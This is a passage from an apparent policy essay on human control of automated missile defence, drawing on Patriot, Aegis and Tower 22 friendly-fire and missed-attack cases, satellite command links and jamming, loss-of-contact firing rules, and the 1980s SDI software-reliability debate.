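On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking the object to identify itself as a friend but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

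The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The battery also had very little to check the symbol against. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system, but had given it little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

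Hawley blames the shootdown on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile themselves, within their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense". On that account, the crew did decide to fire, but their decision failed as a safeguard because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

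Commanders responded by having Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile at the expected location and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

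Psychologists call this mode confusion, which occurs when an operator gives a command that would be safe in one mode while the system is in another. The tactical director either did not know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight because he believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An operator who thinks the interceptor is chasing a missile has no reason to abort.

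The Defense Science Board (2005) investigated Patriot's performance in the war and found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air defence units shared much less information than commanders tended to assume. It also criticised Patriot's operating protocol, which was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

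But the Board also called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. People outside the Patriot batteries made mistakes too. In a third incident, a US aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

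Tighter human control also had a drawback. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

### When the crew decides

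A human decision to fire can go wrong even when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, showed a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles at it.

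Rear Admiral Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and the Secretary of Defense approved his report that August, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the readings as signs of one. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry also faulted an officer for not properly verifying the information he passed to Rogers.

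This counts against assuming that a person makes a weapon safer. The crew would have done better to trust the altitude and speed on their screens. A fully automatic system using the same readings might not have shot down the airliner, depending on its rules for unidentified aircraft near a ship in combat. The decision was also not especially quick by the standards of missile defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, which is longer than a Hwasong-18 burns its engines.

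The US Navy's most recent official findings on a comparable error concern another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg. In December 2024 it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, after Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The first missile destroyed one jet seconds after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the destroyed jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

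The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The cruiser's link for sharing tracks with other units had been down for about three hours that evening, and its identification system had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was not working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Because they did not know about the fault, they could not tell whether an aircraft's silence was evidence of an enemy or a result of the failure. The system's faults also affected other ships, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis.

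Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible for a decision that was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they found failures throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on what the ship's technology showed. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes people more than equipment. It lists poor integration with the rest of the group, too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the captain's understanding of the situation strongly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

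Someone outside the ship also had a chance to intervene. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain had the authority to order a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. There was a supervisor with a veto and direct evidence of a mistake, but the veto came too late to make a difference.

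It is too early to add the largest friendly-fire incident of 2026 to this evidence. In March, U.S. Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, and that the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Unnamed sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. If they are right, a pilot probably fired, and the incident is little evidence about automatic batteries.

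### A real attack that nobody stopped

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. According to the *Washington Post*'s account of the Army's investigation (Stars and Stripes, 2025), an intelligence report had warned about 90 minutes before the strike that local militias were discussing an attack. Radar showed an unknown object approaching the base roughly four minutes before the explosion, but nobody assessed it as a threat or told the troops to take cover.

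According to early reports, the watch team mistook the drone for an American one that was landing. An initial military assessment, described in The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars*, suggested instead that it had flown too low for radar to detect. The Army's investigators concluded that the object did appear on the radar, and that the landing may have distracted the team. Members of the team said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. They were tired, on a 12-hour night shift, and the radar didn't classify objects as drones. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

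Gopalaswamy and Dant use Tower 22 as a warning for Golden Dome, noting that no interceptor was fired. The base had no interceptors, though their wording suggests that somebody withheld a shot. Army Central had turned down its request for a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The base did have electronic equipment for disabling drones or throwing them off course. Most importantly, it had four minutes to send people to the bunkers. An automatic alarm might have saved lives, and a false one would have done little more than disturb people's sleep. The case supports automating warnings much more strongly than automating fire.

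### Comparing the errors

People sometimes fire at friends and overlook enemies, so the fact that they make errors doesn't settle whether to keep a person in the decision. Involving a person may reduce false engagements but let more real attacks through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often alarms are real and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose that an alarm has a probability $q$ of being a real attack, that failing to stop an attack costs $C_m$, and that a false engagement costs $C_f$. Ignoring the cost of the interceptor, and assuming that a shot at a real missile succeeds, firing is the better choice when

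$$q > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a missed warhead is 99 times as bad as a false engagement, it makes sense to fire at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. This is the strongest argument for automating defence against nuclear missiles, because missing one would do so much harm. If a false engagement could itself start a war between nuclear powers, the two errors are much closer in harm, and the defence should fire only on far better evidence.

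The probability that an alarm is real depends on the number of real threats as well as the quality of the software. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries may have had millions of chances to make that mistake. Yet those two aircraft made up 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements that Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of its engagements.

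An operator needs to know which of these situations applies, and the track on the screen doesn't show it. A human supervisor can help by knowing that a war has not started, that friendly aircraft are on their way home, or that a transponder system has been failing all week. The Patriot crew and the Gettysburg's watch lacked this kind of knowledge, and a veto button would not have given it to them.

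### The record on ships and at bases, and in orbit

Supporters of automatic defences can point to decades of service. Patriot succeeded against missiles in 2003, and American warships have defeated hundreds of Houthi drones in the Red Sea, as Gopalaswamy and Dant note. More than 30 of the Navy's surface ships have taken part in that fighting. Hawley himself supports highly automatic operation when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and warns that operators who distrust the system and interfere too much could be overwhelmed.

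But in some of the service history that supporters cite, people approved the shots rather than supervising a weapon that fired automatically. On the Gettysburg, the captain decided to shoot. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but after the 2003 shootdowns the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. In *Controlling armed robots*, the psychologist Hawley describes the Army as slowly backing away from fully automatic use after 25 years of experience.

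Patriot's origins provide a better argument for automation in orbit. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US Army system for stopping nuclear missiles that was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this design was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space but caused trouble when it was moved to the lower atmosphere, where friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks are common. A constellation would also fight mostly above the altitudes where aircraft fly, so it would avoid repeating Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

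However, the comparison with Safeguard holds only once a war has begun. An orbital defence on permanent alert would spend nearly all its life in peacetime, monitoring other countries' routine rocket launches. In a year without an attack, every shot it fired would be a false engagement, even if its software rarely made mistakes. The ratio of harmless objects to enemy missiles would be even higher than the 4,000 to 1 that the Defense Science Board calculated for Iraq.

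A constellation's supervisors would also have less experience and information to draw on than a ship's crew. Houthi forces tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, so crews in the region had real attacks to learn from. Constellation operators would train mostly on simulators, and Hawley doubts that these prepare people well for the extreme situations that would require them to step in. A foreign rocket would carry no American transponder, and its launch team could hardly call the operators and ask them to stop shooting. Even if somebody called, a response as slow as the one in the Red Sea would come too late.

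To remedy Patriot's problems, the Army again required an operator's consent to fire. Requiring consent on a constellation would bring back the delay while an operator decides. Operators would also need better support than those who fired on the Tornado had, including sources of information that don't depend on the constellation's own sensors and a clear indication of when those sources have failed.

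## How could operators be cut off from weapons in orbit?

An approval or a veto is useful only if it reaches the satellite in time, and operators would depend on a chain of antennas, relay satellites and software to deliver it. If the chain failed, a fleet with a human on the loop would either continue with the human out of the loop or stop defending, depending on how its designers had programmed it to behave without contact.

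### How a command reaches a satellite

The US military already controls many satellites from the ground. GAO's *Satellite Control Network* (2023) describes a system of 19 dish antennas at seven sites around the world, with a main control centre in Colorado and a backup in California. Operators use the network to track satellites, check their condition and send them commands.

Each antenna can contact only one satellite at a time, and only while that satellite is above its horizon. If the Earth's radius is $R$, a satellite at height $h$ is visible from this fraction of the Earth's surface:

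$$\frac{h}{2(R+h)}.$$

A single ground station can contact a satellite at a height of 500 km over about 3.6 per cent of the Earth's surface. Seven stations far apart would therefore cover about a quarter of the globe, and a satellite that spent equal time over every part of it would be out of contact for roughly three-quarters of the time. If operators had only a few seconds to veto a shot, that time would usually run out before the satellite came into view of a station.

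The network is also short of capacity. GAO found that it had been running at about 75 per cent of capacity for a decade, although commercial operators treat 70 per cent as the point to add more. Between January 2021 and June 2022, scheduling conflicts led its operators to delete 15,780 planned contacts, or about 29 a day, while roughly 450 a day took place. They could often reschedule a routine health check, but a veto can't wait for a later contact. A fleet of 1,900 interceptors would have 100 satellites for every antenna.

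A constellation would therefore need relay links between satellites, like those in the Brilliant Pebbles design. The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, is building such a network. According to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*, 84 of the 154 satellites planned for its first operational generation were in orbit by October 2026, and the agency expects them to enter service from 2027. The Space Force is also buying a second network, which Host (2026), in *A Closer Look at the USSF's Space Data Network Backbone*, describes as carrying data links for weapon systems such as Golden Dome.

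Both networks are designed to use lasers. GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) explains how two satellites connect. One terminal points a fairly wide beam at the other's expected position. Each terminal then uses the light it receives to correct its aim, and both narrow their beams and track each other while they exchange data. Satellites following one another in the same orbit may have to do this only once, but those in different orbits soon lose their line of sight and have to connect to others quickly. The network's software therefore has to keep working out new routes.

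By December 2024, only two of the four companies that supplied the SDA's demonstration satellites had shown any of the eight planned laser capabilities in orbit. One had shown three and the other had shown one. The agency has since launched newer satellites, so the network may be able to do more now.

The satellite's computer has to check that each command it receives is genuine. Typically, the control centre attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the satellite repeats the calculation to see whether the codes match. A counter or time stamp in the message prevents anyone from recording a valid command and reusing it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a simpler method that the Soviet General Staff used for early nuclear orders, in which military units compared a code in the order with one they had received in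 advance. With either method, a match shows only that the sender has the right code or key.

The computer then checks that the satellite is in a mode that allows the command, carries it out and sends back an acknowledgement. Distance adds little delay, since a signal needs less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. But the acknowledgement can get lost too. An operator who sends a veto and hears nothing cannot know whether the interceptor never received the command or carried it out but its acknowledgement didn't get through.

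### How the chain can break

A jammer transmits a strong signal on the frequency that a receiver is using, which drowns out the real message. Laser links between satellites are hard to jam because their beams are about 1,000 times narrower than radio beams. The link between the ground and the first satellite is more exposed. Clouds can weaken a laser there, so the SDA's satellites also carry radios, which work through cloud but are easier to jam. An enemy would only have to cut off the interceptors that could reach its launch sites during the attack, but it would have to block every relay route to them.

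Nuclear explosions could do more lasting damage. An explosion high above the atmosphere can disturb the layers of charged particles that radio signals pass through, and its electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics across a wide area of the ground. It also leaves radiation trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites over the following months. Laser links between satellites would avoid the radio disruption, but their terminals would still be exposed to the radiation. The constellation is meant to fight in a nuclear war, so its designers can't treat such explosions as a remote possibility.

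An enemy could also attack the ground sites. The SDA's network will depend on operations centres in Alabama and North Dakota and on entry points around the world, according to *SDA’s Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* (Smith, 2026). If one entry point were lost, the satellites could route messages through another, but losing both operations centres would be much worse because the satellites might keep working with nobody able to direct them.

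A faulty update could cut operators off by damaging the satellites' own software, which jamming and attacks on ground sites leave intact. Operators would have to send updates to correct errors and to describe new missiles, and identical satellites would all receive the same mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which would be impossible for thousands of satellites in orbit. If the error were in the software that receives commands, operators could not send a correction. Having many separate interceptors protects the fleet against anti-satellite weapons, but it protects against a faulty update only if operators test each update on a few satellites first.

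### When somebody else sends the commands

A hostile party inside the control network could send commands that satellites accept as genuine. The best-documented attack on a satellite service worked this way, though it targeted modems on the ground. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker got into the network used to manage KA-SAT, a broadband service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attacker sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at the same time. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine.

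Viasat found no evidence that the attack had involved the satellite itself. A factory reset could restore the modems, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often the quickest way to reconnect customers. It took hours to stabilise most of the network and several days to stabilise all of it, much longer than a missile attack would last.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and reports that it disrupted military communications at the start of the war in Ukraine. Viasat says the government users it managed directly were unaffected. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian forces relied on the consumer service.

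The attack shows that a fleet can receive harmful commands through its legitimate channel, and that authentication offers limited protection once an intruder is inside the system that issues them. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could make an interceptor fire, because a military would presumably guard its firing commands much more closely than a company guards its modems. Switching interceptors off might be easier, and would serve an attacker as well as jamming would.

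### Hold fire, or keep the last permission?

Designers have to choose in advance what an interceptor will do when messages stop arriving. Its computer can detect the loss of contact, for example when a regular signal from the control centre doesn't arrive, but it has little information about the cause. A jammer, a broken receiver and a destroyed control centre could all look the same to it. The same rule therefore has to cover both harmless faults and attacks.

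If a person must approve each shot, an interceptor that loses contact stays in its orbit. If someone has pre-delegated authority to fire, it matters whether the interceptor then reverts to holding fire or keeps the last permission it received.

Suppose that during a crisis the United States authorises the constellation, at noon, to destroy any long-range missile that rises from a particular country. At 12:10 jamming cuts off the interceptors that are about to pass over that country. The result depends on what happens next:

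| What happens while the links are down | Interceptors hold fire | Interceptors keep the last permission |
|---|---|---|
| The country launches missiles at 12:20 | No interceptor fires | Interceptors attack the missiles, as authorised |
| The crisis ends at 12:15, and the country launches a weather satellite at 12:40 | The rocket reaches orbit | Interceptors may destroy the rocket, because the order to stand down never arrived |

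If satellites hold fire whenever they lose contact with their operators, an enemy can cheaply disable a fleet that might have cost tens of billions of dollars. Letting the satellites keep acting on the last permission they received removes that incentive to cut them off, but leaves armed machines in orbit that nobody can recall.

The comparison depends on how likely each event is. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack while the links are down, $e$ the share of its damage that the interceptors would prevent, and $b$ the chance of a false engagement that operators would have stopped if they had been in contact. With $C_m$ again standing for the harm of a missed attack and $C_f$ for that of a false engagement, keeping the permission is the better rule when

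$$a\,e\,C_m > b\,C_f.$$

Keeping the permission to fire is better only if a missed attack is more than ten times as bad as a false engagement, assuming a 1 per cent chance of an attack, a 5 per cent chance of a false engagement, and interceptors that would prevent half the damage. Many people would accept that ratio for a nuclear attack, at least if the false engagement did not itself start a war.

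But the choice of rule changes these probabilities. If an enemy knows that the interceptors hold fire when they lose contact, it has good reason to jam them before attacking, so a loss of contact during a crisis is more likely to signal an attack. If the chance of an attack rises to 10 per cent, keeping the permission is better even if a missed attack is only slightly worse than a false engagement. If the enemy knows that the interceptors keep their permission, it gains much less from jamming. More of the interruptions will then be ordinary faults, which weakens the case for letting the fleet fire during them. A permission that expired after a set time would be a compromise, but the enemy could jam for longer.

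Gopalaswamy and Dant raise a related problem by asking what would happen once an adversary learned what makes the system more automated. Jamming would be one obvious thing to try.

Neither rule would protect against a surprise attack if a human had to approve every shot, as General Guetlein described for peacetime. The last instruction before the jamming began would have been to wait for approval, so the interceptors would hold fire whether they followed that instruction or a default. To respond, they would need authority to fire when they lost contact. An ordinary equipment fault that cut contact could then arm the fleet and leave operators unable to disarm it.

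### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with its nuclear missiles, because an American strike could have killed everyone authorized to order retaliation. One of its answers was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and says it entered combat duty in 1985. The design that Podvig reports was more cautious than the one in popular accounts, which describe a machine that would have launched a nuclear strike by itself.

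In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. The post had to confirm that nuclear explosions had taken place and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. One way to send the order was through Perimeter, whose command missiles could transmit it to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

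It isn't known how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they might have activated during a "threatening period" after warning the adversary. According to Podvig, the idea had too little support among the leadership and the system never operated that way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation before launching. He cautions that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

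In the jamming scenario's terms, Perimeter kept its last permission after contact was lost. But losing contact could not by itself give the crew permission to launch, and even with permission they needed physical evidence of an attack. The designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

A constellation could copy the rule that its weapons stay physically disabled until the leadership acts, but it could not wait for explosions before firing. Soviet planners could accept that wait because they expected enough missiles to survive. One document is based on the assumption that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would be left, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. An interceptor has to destroy the missile before anything explodes, so its computer would have to rely on sensor data alone.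 However, a mistaken interception would be far less destructive in itself than a mistaken nuclear launch, so it may be reasonable to require less proof.

Russia's main nuclear command system had a fault with the opposite effect in the late 1990s. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the decaying system periodically went into a neutral mode ("loss of regime") in which it could not send commands. This weakened Russia's ability to retaliate but didn't cause a launch. Such a fault is easier to tolerate when it is brief and unpredictable. If an interceptor fleet held fire whenever it lost contact, an enemy would have some control over when the fault occurred.

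### Dependence on private companies

Companies could also come to control parts of the chain. SpaceX, which is already developing an interceptor prototype, has won a $2.29 billion contract for a network to connect military sensors and weapons and a $4.16 billion contract for satellites to track airborne threats, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX lands $4.16 billion Pentagon contract tied to Golden Dome shield*. The company also builds its own satellites and laser terminals and launches them itself, according to *Muskova tvrtka gradi Pentagonov štit protiv projektila* in the Croatian business magazine Lider. The Pentagon says that SpaceX won't be the only supplier.

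Congress has prohibited the most direct form of dependence. Section 1653 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US military policy, bars "privatized or subscription-based" interception. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) links the ban to a consortium that included SpaceX. A copy of the U.S. Code updated in September 2026 still contains the ban, under the title *Prohibition on privatized or subscription-based missile defense intercept capabilities*.

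Under the law, the armed forces must own and operate any system that physically destroys missiles or other airborne threats, and the Pentagon may not pay for interceptions through a subscription, a fee for each service or any other recurring fee. Only federal officials and members of the armed forces, not company employees, may decide to engage, which includes choosing targets and authorising a launch. This section of the law does not specify whether an official must make that decision separately for each shot.

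But the same law allows contractors to design, build, test and maintain the weapons. The Pentagon may also buy commercial services for tracking threats and carrying data, if they "do not directly involve the execution or command" of an interception. The section does not define "directly". A commercial network that relayed an order to fire would be close to that limit, and if it failed, the military could lose contact with every interceptor it owned. A contractor that maintained the software might also be the only organisation able to repair a faulty update quickly. In the Viasat attack, Viasat owned the satellite, but another company ran the part of the ground network that the attacker entered.

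Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that if one company provided the software connecting sensors to interceptors, it would become "a single point of failure" and gain leverage over the government. They want the government to require open interfaces, so that different companies' equipment can work together, and to have a neutral contractor connect everything.

There is already some evidence that SpaceX has leverage over the US government. After Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, feuded with President Trump in 2025, White House officials concluded that the government could not cancel the company's military contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America’s War Machine*. This shows that the government had little ability to change supplier when it considered doing so, but not that SpaceX has interfered with a military system or threatened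 to.

The SDA's relay network, with satellites from York Space Systems, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, could give the Pentagon an alternative to SpaceX's network, but launching it could be difficult. The SDA's two most recent launches, in July and October 2026, both used SpaceX's Falcon 9, which the company plans to retire. Boggioni (2026), in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*, cites a Politico report that SpaceX declined to carry three future military missions, two of them for the SDA, and that no other company offered to take them. A senior Space Force official played down the concern. A shortage of rockets could leave operators with fewer relay satellites and fewer routes around a jammer, though it wouldn't cut them off in the middle of an attack.

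## Can the software tell an attack from something else?

A constellation that receives every command correctly can still fire at the wrong rocket. Donald Latham, who oversaw command and control at the Pentagon in the mid-1980s, said a boost-phase defence would have to act within two or three minutes of launch, and "you'd better make sure it isn't a friendly launch", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*. Computer scientists at the time argued mostly about whether anyone could trust the software to stop a real attack, and less about whether it would leave harmless rockets alone, although a wrong assumption about what a missile looks like could cause either failure.

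### Parnas's objection

David Parnas, a software engineer, sat on the panel that advised the SDIO on computing for battle management. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) says his reasons were technical. He had never objected to defence work as such, and had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft.

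His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge bends a little more when it carries a little more weight, so tests at a few loads are a good guide to the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it down a different branch and produce a completely different result. Testing some cases therefore gives much less assurance about the others.

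Programmers release software with mistakes in it, then correct the mistakes they find in use. Parnas described the Navy flying programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought this process would be impossible for strategic defence, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would be too short for anyone to find and repair an error.

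To write software that recognises a missile and filters out noise, programmers would also have to assume how enemy missiles and decoys behave, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of the battle. Parnas had seen software keep working through failures only under four conditions, none of which would hold during an attack on the defence: engineers could predict the failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, there was computing power to spare, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

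Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might still work, but in his view nobody could be confident of that beforehand. He was also judging it against President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which requires a nearly perfect defence. A constellation built to stop a few North Korean missiles could be useful with a much lower success rate. But the smaller goal would not excuse shooting down someone's satellite launcher by mistake.

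Other computer scientists had similar doubts. Herbert Lin warned in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Scientific American, 1985) that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible.

### The case for loose coordination

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, replied in December 1985 with its *Summer Study 1985*. The report accepted that the software would contain errors because of its size, and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war. It still concluded that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed within several years, provided that the SDIO changed the design of the whole system. The contractors had chosen their sensors and weapons first and expected battle management to cost less than 5 per cent of the total, as though they could add it at the end.

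The group wanted to organise the satellites into local battle groups, whose membership would change as the satellites moved. Each battle group would track and shoot on its own, and only command authority and the overall picture of the battle would stay central. The main drawback would be lower efficiency, because two battle groups might shoot at the same missile. The group estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent, and thought simpler software was worth that small loss.

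Loose coordination would also make testing easier. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. The group hoped to judge a whole defence the same way, from tests of its parts. It also proposed feeding simulated data to satellites already in orbit to check that they responded correctly.

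Splitting the fleet into battle groups is a good answer to the problem of size, but it works better for broken hardware than for mistaken identity. If each of 1,000 interceptors has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mechanical fault, about ten will fail and the rest can carry on. But if all 1,000 run the same software and it labels a new satellite launcher as a missile, every interceptor that sees the launcher will make the same mistake, whichever battle group it is in.

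Having battle groups work alone could even remove a safeguard, because each group would have fewer other sensors to check its conclusions against. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on technology, pointed out in *SDI* (1988) that battle managers that don't share tracks are also more complicated, because each has to maintain more tracks and may have to separate warheads from decoys by itself. The agency added that nobody had published the analysis behind the 20 per cent estimate.

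Supporters later presented Brilliant Pebbles as the decentralised design that the critics had overlooked. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), from a conservative think tank that favoured the programme, argued that a fault in one small computer would not spread to the others. It called for exhaustive testing with simulated attacks, which the software would process exactly as it would real ones. It also called for a military commander to authorise the start of any battle, so that a computer error could not begin one.

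The simulations would test the code thoroughly, but only against attacks that somebody had thought of. Requiring a commander's permission would prevent a false alarm in peacetime from leading straight to a shot. Once the commander gave permission, however, software would still pick the targets, as it would have after the enabling command for Brilliant Pebbles.

### The 1988 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment put both sides of the dispute on its advisory panel. The members included Parnas, Charles Seitz, who had compiled the Eastport report, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for the Safeguard missile defence's software. The agency concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war, by which it meant a probability large enough to take seriously. It arbitrarily defined catastrophic failure as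 losing at least 90 per cent of the expected performance, so that a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer.

The agency did not put a number on the probability, because it found no sound way to calculate one. Instead it listed features that large, dependable systems tend to share and looked for them in three cases:

| Feature | Strategic Defense Initiative | Safeguard | US telephone network |
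|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | No | No | Yes |
| Predictable environment | No | No | Yes |
| Failures cost little | No | No | Yes |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |

People who designed and maintained the telephone network's switching systems told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably at first, despite rigorous tests, and that new software had about one error in every thousand lines. Optimists had often cited the network as proof that software of this size could work. Safety features can also introduce faults. NASA postponed an early space shuttle launch 20 minutes before lift-off because a backup computer failed to synchronise with the four main ones.

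The SDIO replied that its software problems were manageable, and that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system. Minuteman is a weak comparison for identification, because it flies to coordinates that people have chosen, whereas an interceptor's software has to identify what its sensors have detected. Aegis does have to identify targets, and its crews have sometimes made serious mistakes in doing so.

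The agency's famous warning is about missed warheads. The agency discussed mistaken shots separately, under software safety, and said that an unsafe defence might accidentally destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle. It found no standard way to measure that danger. The 1988 finding is therefore strong evidence against expecting a nearly perfect defence on the first attempt, but it does not show how often such a defence would fire at something harmless.

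### What has changed since 1985

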